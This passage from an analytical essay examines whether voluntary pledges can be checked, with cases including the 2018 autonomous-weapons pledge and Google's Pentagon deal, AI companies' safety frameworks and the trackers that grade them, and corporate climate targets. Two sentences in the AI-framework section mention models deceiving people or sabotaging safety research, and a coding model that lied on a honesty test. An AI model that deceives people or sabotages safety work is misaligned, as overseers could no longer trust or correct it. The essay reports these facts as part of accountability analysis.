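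His reading also applies well beyond Google. His longer essay quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, who presented the department's agreements with eight companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle, as support for "all lawful use cases". If building Gemini breaks the pledge, building those companies' main products probably does too. Turner could still be right, because a pledge can be very demanding, but few people who signed in 2018 can have thought they were ruling out work at so many of the largest employers in their field.

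The table compares his reading with a narrower one, under which people support a weapon only if they knowingly help to build, sell or operate it.

| What the signatory does | Narrow reading | Turner's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writes targeting software for a drone that kills without human approval | Breach | Breach |
| Loosens a model's filters, knowing that the Pentagon will use it in such a drone | Breach | Breach |
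| Improves Gemini after the April 2026 contract | No breach | Breach |
| Improves a model that anyone, including an army, can download | No breach | Unclear |
| Runs Google's payroll | No breach | Unclear |

Even an outsider with every relevant fact, including the full contract and a log of every military request to Gemini, would have to choose a reading of the 2018 pledge to settle the case in the third row. The pledge therefore fails the test of precision in that case, which is the situation of the signatories Turner was writing about.

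### Selling access and building weapons

Google defended its classified AI deal with the Pentagon by distinguishing general products from weapons. A spokesperson said the company was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The company also said it still opposed using AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home unless people properly oversee it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026).

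Hassabis had made a similar distinction a year earlier, in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He pointed out that anyone can use freely available models for anything, and he considered such models a commodity. He said Google would concentrate its custom work on fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

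Google has acted on the distinction at least once. After advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, it told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web reports that records seen by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner credits the company for this, though he adds that a review can only stop projects whose purpose the reviewers can see.

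Two of Elon Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, reportedly entered the same contest. Musk signed the 2018 pledge as an individual, but he would find it hard to argue that a company he controls acts without his support. The harder question is whether the contest concerns the kind of weapons the pledge covers. Knowing that software turns the spoken word "left" into an instruction for a swarm isn't enough to tell whether a person will approve each attack. An outsider with the technical specifications could probably tell, so the main obstacle here is missing facts rather than the pledge's wording.

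The text of the pledge doesn't draw a line between access and weapons, though a company could reasonably draw one. If "support" covered only people who build weapons, it would add nothing to "participate in". Google's defence fits its own 2018 AI principles better. Unlike the pledge, those principles ruled out weapons only if their "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and a general-purpose model has no such principal purpose.

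### Staying in order to have influence

People also defend staying by arguing that it does more good than leaving. Hassabis told his biographer, in a passage Turner quotes, that he had given up trying to bind Google with formal structures and had decided to build trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner answers that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract, and that the contract contains no binding concession to employees who objected.

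The evidence on influence is mixed. Someone's objections seem to have mattered in the drone contest, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse than the contract Google signed. Turner also infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but this inference is shaky. Turner agrees elsewhere that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he wanted, so someone could have privately threatened to leave without getting better terms.

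But the pledge has no exception for signatories who do more good by staying. A signatory persuaded by the argument that staying gives them influence has a reason to withdraw from the pledge, or perhaps to break it, but can't use that argument to claim they kept it.

### Jeff Dean's departure

In a 2018 article for the technology news site DIGIT, Adams named Dean among the pledge's prominent signatories. Early in 2026, Dean publicly repeated his opposition to autonomous weapons and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over similar terms. Turner had named Dean as the one person whose departure might change Google's position, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.

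Dean's departure became public on 5 August 2026, just over three months after the contract. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest. The company is called Discovery Loop, and Fortune (2026) names the colleagues as Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. A press report that Turner quotes says the group wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Turner added a note to his essay saying that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal, but that Dean had "thereby honored his 2018 pledge".

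Turner can say this consistently because the signatories promised conduct, not motives. Someone who leaves for an unrelated reason stops supporting the weapons, just as someone who resigns in protest does. The motive matters only for estimating the pledge's effect. Leaving also doesn't settle whether Dean broke his promise between April and August. He did on Turner's reading, but he did not come close to breaking it on the narrow reading.

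Other departures are easier to interpret. Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner knew of one besides himself, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. People can resign on principle without having signed a pledge, so these cases are clearer evidence that the contract mattered to some staff than that the pledge did.

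### A promise about buying DNA

The protein designers' 2024 commitments include a much more precise promise. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standard practice of screening orders for dangerous sequences. A protein designed on a computer is only data until someone makes it, which usually involves ordering DNA that encodes it and putting that DNA into cells. A supplier that screens the order can therefore stop a dangerous protein from being made.

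An outsider with a laboratory's invoices and a list of suppliers that screen could check this promise in an afternoon. A few cases are hard to judge, such as when a professor signs but a student places the orders, or when a supplier screens most orders but not very short ones. Still, readers would probably agree on nearly all cases. They would agree far less often about another promise in the same document, to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm, because two biologists who knew everything about an experiment could reasonably disagree about whether it was likely to cause such harm.

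The drafters also referred to industry standards, leaving others to decide which sequences count as dangerous and how to look for them. Suppliers can therefore improve their methods without asking the 186 signatories to sign again. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this is a small amount of delegation. It keeps a precise promise from going out of date, but the promise would weaken if suppliers relaxed the standard.

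The promise is easy to judge partly because it concerns a purchase, which leaves a record, rather than the harm the scientists want to prevent. A signatory who never ordered any DNA could design a toxin and publish its sequence without breaking the promise. The promise is also easy to keep. Many large suppliers already screen their orders, so most signatories may not have had to change anything. A precise pledge can almost always be kept and still have very little effect, like the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues described.

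### What precision costs

Exact wording lets people work around a promise and still say truthfully that they kept it. Suppose signatories had promised that any weapon they built would fire only when a person pressed a button. A manufacturer could have an operator press the button every two seconds while software chose the targets. Similarly, a promise about DNA suppliers may not cover a laboratory that makes DNA with its own machine.

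A clear line may also forbid too much. The Google employees who asked for a ban on classified work chose a line that anyone with access to the contracts could apply, but it would have excluded a classified system for scheduling aircraft repairs as well as one for choosing targets. Turner signed their letter because he preferred this line to none, although he thought it was in the wrong place.

New technology can make precise wording outdated. In 2018, a researcher worried about autonomous weapons would naturally have pictured software written for a weapon. If the pledge had ruled out only writing such software, it would not have covered a general-purpose model that drafts emails and may also help select targets. Every signatory working on Gemini could then have cited the text in 2026 to show that their work was allowed. The pledge can be applied to this work only because it uses the vague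 word "support", but that vagueness also means nobody can settle whether the work breaks the pledge.

Speaking of his attempts to negotiate a safety charter with Google, Hassabis said that principles set years in advance are unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The history of AI since 2018 gives this some support. He told Perrigo that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That alternative has a serious defect as a commitment, because almost any decision can pass the test if the people who make it also do the weighing. Turner objects that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it".

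DeepMind's history also shows that precise wording can make the end of a promise easy to see without preventing it. According to Hassabis, the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. That was far more precise than "support", but by 2025 it no longer applied. Perrigo could state flatly that the promise was gone, because Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

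Drafters can write a rule and also appoint someone to interpret it. Turner tried this in a 25-page proposal sent to Hassabis before the deal. It would have barred Google's AI from systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate human control over each engagement". "Appropriate" is no clearer here than in the Pentagon contract, but "each engagement" narrows it considerably. A neutral auditor would have verified compliance. The proposal also exempted research and development, so on a strict reading Google could have adopted Turner's terms and still left signatories at Google in breach of a pledge that forbids supporting the "development" of these weapons.

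A pledge for individuals could be tighter still. Signatories might promise to leave within six months if their employer supplies a model they work on to an armed force under a contract that doesn't prohibit its use to kill people without human approval of each attack. Anyone with the contract and a staff list could check whether signatories had kept that promise. This wording would also have made it obvious to every researcher at a large technology company that signing could mean leaving their job, and the organisers would probably have collected far fewer than 5,218 names.

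## Who checks whether signatories keep their word

Exact wording doesn't help much if nobody can apply it. For example, a pledge to leave any employer that sells its models to an army without firm limits would be easy to check with Google's Pentagon contract and a staff list. But Google hasn't published the contract, and no public list shows which of its researchers work on Gemini.

### Four steps in checking a pledge

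To monitor a pledge, someone has to observe an act, attribute it to a signatory, judge whether the text forbids it, and publish the verdict. If each of these four steps succeeded for 80% of the breaches that reached it, only about 41% of breaches would end in a published verdict (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If nobody observed the acts, none would, however good the judges were.

Even when a product is public, outsiders can have trouble checking whether a company has kept its commitments. Users of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3, couldn't see which model it ran on. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*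 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about these evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new, unannounced model.

Attribution can fail even when an act is public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes questions put to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. With individuals, attribution can fail over something as simple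 as a name, as Heyman and colleagues found with some of the Elsevier signatories.

OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog, disagreed over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous", though several outside readers found it clear. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability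 and relied on substitutes. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

A numerical limit makes compliance easier to judge, but people can still argue about what the limit covers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the text contained that exception, this looks like a breach.

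Companies that judge their own compliance also have a stake in the result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding them could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but outsiders have to take his word for that.

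Publishing the findings is the easiest step to overlook. Since January 2026, California has required large AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the state could investigate the Codex release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. If officials investigated the release and closed the case without publishing their findings, people who had relied on OpenAI's promise would not learn whether the company had kept it.

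### Scoring sixteen companies on their White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all sixteen companies that made commitments to the Biden administration, seven in July 2023 and nine later. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and wrote criteria for scoring a yes. To pass on the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for instance, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection did.

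Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 combinations (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributes the disagreements partly to the ambiguity of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with eleven companies scoring zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed scores.

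A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn a yes, not that the company left its weights unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments promised any public reporting, so a company could have protected its weights well, published nothing, and kept its word. It might also have had a good reason for silence, because a detailed description of its security could help thieves. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models at all and have few weights to protect. The commitments also covered only new models more powerful than the existing ones, whereas the researchers scored each company on its flagship model.

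High scores need the same caution. The average for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, was 92.2%, but companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Wang and colleagues judged the evidence carefully and published a justification for every verdict, but they could see only what companies had chosen to show, so a yes rests on the company's own account of what it did. Their scores are therefore closer to a measure of disclosure than of how often companies kept their commitments.

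The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the gap would reflect screening rather than an effect of signing.

They recommend that future commitments include a duty to publish evidence, such as a report after six months on what the company has done about each promise. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 accepted a version of this duty. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA collection of AI policy documents. When that summit opened in February 2025, anyone could check online which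 companies had published one.

### Trackers of AI companies

Governments left most of this checking to nonprofits. By late 2026 several trackers of AI companies existed, though not all of them were being updated.

- The AI Safety Index appears twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.
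- SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.
- Watchtower, run by the Midas Project, logs changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.
- The Seoul Commitment Tracker, also from The Midas Project (2025), graded all sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. Ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment publicly. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F.
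- AI Lab Watch scores companies' safety practices. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, rebuilt it in 2025 and last updated it that September.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published safety policies without grading them. In 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had one.

Official bodies now rely on this work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a civil society tracker when it describes what followed the Seoul summit.

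Most of the index measures good practice, whether or not a company promised it, so a tracker's grade is not a record of kept promises. A company that promised nothing can get an F without breaking its word. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came near certain danger thresholds. A single number is also hard to interpret, and a reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, would mean.

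The people who run trackers also have their own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the institute's index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The institute averages the grades of several experts to limit the influence of any one of them, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. It also concedes that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are truthful.

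There is no clear case of a company changing course because of a tracker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the rise in participation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025 that five companies were taking part for the first time. Five of nine responded again in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Answering a questionnaire is a modest concession, and four of the five companies that answered in 2026 are the ones the reviewers criticised for retreating from their pledges. xAI published a fuller safety framework six months after the Midas Project marked it down, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

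The institute keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next, so it could use its own data to test whether companies improve faster on the practices it grades than on similar practices it does not grade.

Trackers can do little about a company that writes itself an easier promise. Just before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance that was much thinner than its voluntary safety policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked the company against this document would probably pass the company, because Anthropic had designed the document to be easy to meet. AI companies still write most of the rules that trackers judge them by, whereas in financial auditing a separate board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

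### A registry for individual researchers

No registry seems to follow individual researchers who have signed a pledge. The nearest thing is *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the advocacy group ControlAI of inconsistent statements and broken promises by major AI companies and their leaders. It doesn't cover ordinary signatories, and it can't show how often promises are kept because it leaves out those that were.

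A registry to check whether the 5,218 signatories of the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons kept their word would have incomplete public evidence, because much of what researchers do leaves no public trace.

| Act | Public trace | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doing research | Papers with authors, employers and often funders | Classified or unpublished work, and who did what |
| Inventing something | Patent applications that name the inventors | Inventions that the employer keeps secret |
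| Changing jobs | Staff pages, conference programmes, online profiles | The project the person works on |
| Accepting a public grant | Grant databases | Subcontracts, consulting fees, classified contracts |
| Writing code for an employer | Usually none | Nearly everything |
| Turning down a project | None | The refusal itself |

These traces would have worked fairly well for checking on the physicists who refused "Star Wars" money, since most university grants are on record. They would work badly for the 2018 pledge, because a machine-learning engineer at a large company can go years without putting their name to anything public. A refusal is the best evidence that a pledge has changed someone's conduct, but outsiders won't learn of it unless the person mentions it.

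A registry would therefore have to ask signatories whether they still hold to the pledge. Once a year seems about right, and again whenever someone changes jobs, because employment details go out of date quickly. The July 2026 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list shows Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori at Google, but all three had left those companies by October. Signatories could confirm the pledge or withdraw. They could also explain how they read a disputed word such as "support" or mention work they had turned down. If someone didn't reply, the registry would record the date of their last answer. Several years of silence would suggest a lapse but would not be evidence of a breach. Annual answers would also show when people stopped holding to the pledge, which the Elsevier study could not.

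Checking whether signatories keep their word would take a modest amount of work every year, indefinitely. Ten minutes a year for each of 5,218 signatories comes to about 870 hours, or about half a full-time job. A volunteer might manage that for a year or two. AI Lab Watch, which depends on one person, had gone more than a year without an update by late 2026.

The registry should be slow to pass judgement. If a signatory works on Gemini, it could record that fact and the person's reading of the pledge, and let readers decide whether the two are consistent. Before publishing anything damaging, it should write to the person, allow at least a month for a reply, and print the reply in full beside the entry. Someone who had no part in compiling the entry should hear appeals, and the registry should announce corrections as prominently as accusations. It also shouldn't treat silence as an admission.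 OpenAI could answer the Midas Project through a spokesperson and a long safety report, but an engineer with a confidentiality agreement may not be free to say what they work on, even to clear their name.

### False accusations, harassment and reluctance to sign

If breaches were rare, even a fairly accurate search would flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 signatories break the pledge in a given year. The registry's search catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 4,900, which is 147 people. Of the 207 people flagged, 71% have done nothing wrong. Such mistakes could easily happen when two engineers share a name, a scientist is listed on a paper for helping with the statistics, or a company has a weapons division on another continent. A flag should therefore lead to a private question and never straight to a public entry.

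People could also use a correct entry to hurt someone. A researcher listed as having broken a pledge on autonomous weapons might get threats as well as criticism, and an employer that wants military contracts might pass over one listed as having kept it. Foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of who works on what. A registry's operators could reduce these risks, but not eliminate them, by listing employers but not teams or locations, and by removing entries when they have evidence of threats. The remaining risk is easier to justify for a chief executive who advertised the pledge than for a graduate student who signed it.

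Some people would refuse to sign if a registry were going to track them. Those who expect never to be tempted have little to fear from it, so it would mostly deter people whose conduct a pledge might have changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 signatories, 300 were tempted to take military funding and the pledge changed the conduct of 30 of them. If a registry deterred half of those 300, the pledge would have to change the conduct of one in five of the remaining 150, instead of one in ten, to have the same effect. It might well do so, because people behave more carefully when others are watching. But even if the pledge no longer changed anyone's conduct, the keeping rate would rise from 88% to about 91% because fewer tempted people had signed, and the organisers could easily mistake that rise for success.

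### Anonymous signatures

In the July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) appear only as "Anonymous" with the name of an employer, which gives some idea of how many people want this kind of protection. A few of the 867 named entries are hardly easier to trace, such as one that gives only "Jun" and "Google". These people were signing a petition, which exposes them less than a promise about their own work would. Organisers of a pledge who insisted on full names might lose a quarter of their signatories or more, probably including some whose employers would mind most, but if they accepted anonymous names, the public couldn't check whether those signatories kept their word.

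As a compromise, a trusted organisation could hold the names in confidence. It would confirm that each signatory was a real employee, send out the yearly questions, compare the answers with papers and patents, and publish only totals. It might report that 240 of 267 anonymous signatories still held to the pledge, 9 had withdrawn, and 18 had not replied. For a large pledge, it could check only a random sample. Checking 400 of the 5,218 signatories would be enough to estimate the share who had kept the pledge to within about five percentage points, as long as the organisation could trace nearly everyone in the sample and find out what they had been working on.

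Signatories would have to trust the organisation to protect their names from hackers, court orders and employers. Outsiders would have to trust its count of broken pledges, though an auditor could inspect the names under a duty of confidentiality. Colleagues would learn how many people had broken the pledge but not which ones, so a signatory who broke it in secret would keep their reputation.

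## What happened to corporate climate pledges

A large company's promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions is among the easiest pledges to check, because it usually has a number and a date, and many companies report their progress every year. An anonymous researcher's pledge is about the hardest to check. Hundreds of the corporate promises came due in 2020, so they offer a test of whether a precise, public promise lasts when nobody punishes failure.

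### The parts of an emissions target

A target compares a company's emissions in a base year with its emissions in an end year. Suppose a company emitted 1 million tonnes in 2010 and promised a 24% cut by 2020. It keeps the promise if it emits no more than 760,000 tonnes in 2020. With an interim target of, say, 880,000 tonnes in 2015, outsiders could check whether the company was on course. A company that picks a base year with unusually high emissions has less left to cut.

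A company also has to specify which emissions its target covers. Scope 1 is emissions from the company's own chimneys and vehicles, scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 is everything else, from its suppliers' emissions to those from customers using its products. Most of a carmaker's emissions come from its customers' driving, so it could meet a target for scopes 1 and 2 without changing its cars.

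Some companies promise to cut emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. If a company keeps a promise to cut emissions per unit by 24% while its output grows by 50%, its total emissions rise by 14% (0.76 × 1.5 = 1.14). Such a promise may be a poor one, but anyone with the company's figures can tell whether it was kept. That is harder with a promise not to "support" a weapon, because people can disagree about what counts as support.

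### Targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' emissions reports. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

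Of these companies, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on the target before the outcome was known. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target, for example, was missing from the airline's financial statements when 2020 arrived. By then Finnair had two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

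Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 silent companies quietly dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% went silent in 2020. Where the target that disappeared was for total emissions, the researchers could compare it with the company's later emissions, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed it. Applying that share to all 320 is a guess, but it shows how much the keeping rate depends on how the silent companies are counted.

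| Treatment of the 320 silent companies | Share of companies that met their targets |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% (633 of 721) |
| Assume that 63.2% of them missed | About 72% (751 of 1,041) |
| Count all of them as missing | 61% (633 of 1,041) |

Even the lowest of these figures may overstate success. A company that met one target and stopped reporting on another counts as a success, and the study leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP. The outcomes are also self-reported, although companies that admitted failure had in fact cut their emissions less.

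These shares don't measure the targets' effect. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, which looks like screening. Emissions fell about as fast at companies that went silent about their targets as at those that met them.

### What a missed target cost

The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The press covered three of the 88 companies, compared with 48 of those that succeeded, and the researchers found no coverage of the targets that vanished.

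The researchers then checked whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. They looked at share prices and trading in the days around each disclosure, environmental proposals from shareholders of American companies, the tone of press coverage, and rating agencies' scores for environmental performance. Companies that missed their targets did not do significantly worse than companies that met them on any of these measures, except that one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. With only 88 failures, the tests might not have detected a modest penalty, but they would probably have detected a large one.

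Companies that announced targets, by contrast, had received more favourable press coverage and higher environmental scores, though their share prices did not rise. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and later let it disappear without any visible penalty.

The three failures that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Over the twelve trading days around the headlines, Kraft Heinz shares did 5.8% worse than expected from the market's movements, and FedEx shares did 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news also moves share prices, so two cases are very weak evidence that the headlines caused the underperformance. But if publicity does hurt, it hurts companies that admit missing their targets, which gives a manager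 who expects to miss one a reason to stop mentioning it.

Mandatory reporting may even give companies more reason to drop their climate targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. They add that claims of success may simply be less reliable where no law requires disclosure. Failures and disappearances were both rarer in countries with a freer press.

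Monitoring a pledge takes four steps, and the one that failed here was publishing the verdict. The data existed, and the arithmetic was easy. Jiang and colleagues propose announcing the outcome on a fixed date, as companies do with their earnings, so that journalists and investors would notice when a company had nothing to announce.

### Deadlines and removals at the Science Based Targets initiative

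The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), backed by CDP, the UN Global Compact and several environmental organisations, checks whether companies' targets are ambitious enough to fit international climate goals. A company first commits publicly to setting a target and then has 24 months to submit one. SBTi may ask for changes before it approves and lists the target, but outsiders see only the initial commitment and the approval.

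Until early 2023, SBTi silently deleted companies that missed the deadline from its list. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, recovered the deletions from monthly Internet Archive copies of the list. He found that anyone relying on the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. SBTi now keeps companies that miss the deadline on the list and marks them "Commitment Removed". In a statement in edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges*, SBTi called the new policy "a major disincentive" to committing without acting.

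In March 2024 SBTi applied the label to the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart. Net zero means cutting emissions almost completely and removing whatever remains. According to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*, 590 companies had made such commitments, so 41% missed the deadline. SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), its report on the recruitment drive behind these commitments, highlights a success rate of 84%. Both figures can be right because the report counts a company as successful if it had any target approved or under review, even one covering only the next five to ten years. Of the 239 companies, 60% had such a target. The report also leaves out companies that withdrew silently during a grace period.

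About half of the companies that answered SBTi's survey named scope 3 emissions as an obstacle to setting a net-zero target. Some companies had lost track of their commitments when staff left, and some didn't know they had made one until the final reminders arrived. Organisations with sustainability departments let public promises lapse within about five years of making them. An individual signatory can't lose track of a pledge through staff turnover, but usually gets no reminders either.

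The label brought few companies back. Of the 62 that had submitted nothing and answered SBTi's questions, 92% said they still intended to submit. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found in 2025 that only 17 of the 239 had since obtained approval for a net-zero target, though others may have been waiting for a decision. Unilever said it still aimed for net zero by 2039, under a definition that differs from SBTi's. Unilever, Microsoft and Procter & Gamble had also signed the Climate Pledge, which sets no limit on offsets, or payments for emission cuts or removals elsewhere. SBTi lets companies offset only about the last 10% of their emissions. A body that can only remove companies from its list loses much of its power when they can join a more lenient one.

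Removal also applies only to companies that fail to submit a target. The studies in Kaspereit's review differ on whether approved targets reduce emissions. One found emissions 4% to 15% lower at companies with such targets. Another found no reduction after accounting for whether an outside firm had checked the company's figures. In that study, companies with checked figures cut their emissions relative to their size by 3.3%. If that result holds up, outside checking reduced emissions more than the targets did.

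SBTi published a new standard in June 2026 that will require companies to assess their results within 12 months of a target's end date. Larger companies will also need independent assurance of the figures, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*. That would make it harder for a target to disappear as Finnair's did. But the commitment itself is weaker. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains that companies now pursue their targets "on a best-efforts basis", so a company that misses its target can say it tried. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that the standard is so flexible that SBTi's approval may no longer distinguish ambitious targets from minimal ones. Companies can't submit targets under the new standard until February 2027, so nobody knows yet how it will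 work.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks cause most of their emissions indirectly, through the companies they lend to. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in April 2021, asked its members to bring their lending and investment into line with net zero by 2050. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, describe its rules as among the strictest of any climate initiative for banks. Members had 18 months to set targets for 2030 in the sectors where they could make the most difference, and three years to cover all or most of nine polluting sectors, such as coal, steel and transport. They had to report their progress publicly and, within four years, have a third party check their targets. The alliance could expel a bank that didn't report, but it is unclear whether a bank that reported but missed its targets would have faced any sanction.

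As early as 2022, some banks threatened to leave their joint climate pledge over a related UN campaign's strict terms for phasing out fossil fuels, and American banks were worried about legal risks. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership itself broke antitrust rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). This accusation is awkward for a joint pledge because coordinating more effectively makes its members look more like a cartel.

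The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the departures from late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election promising more oil and gas drilling. American banks left first and Canadian banks followed, according to ESG Dive (2025). Chronicle India's *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) reports that six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. The timing suggests that politics mattered more than new information about the cost of the targets, but it doesn't show whether a given bank left because it feared prosecution or because it already wanted to leave.

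Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance issued new guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility. If this was meant to keep members, it didn't work, because several more prominent banks, including British ones, left over the following months. On 27 August the alliance suspended its activities and asked the remaining members to vote on ending membership altogether. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

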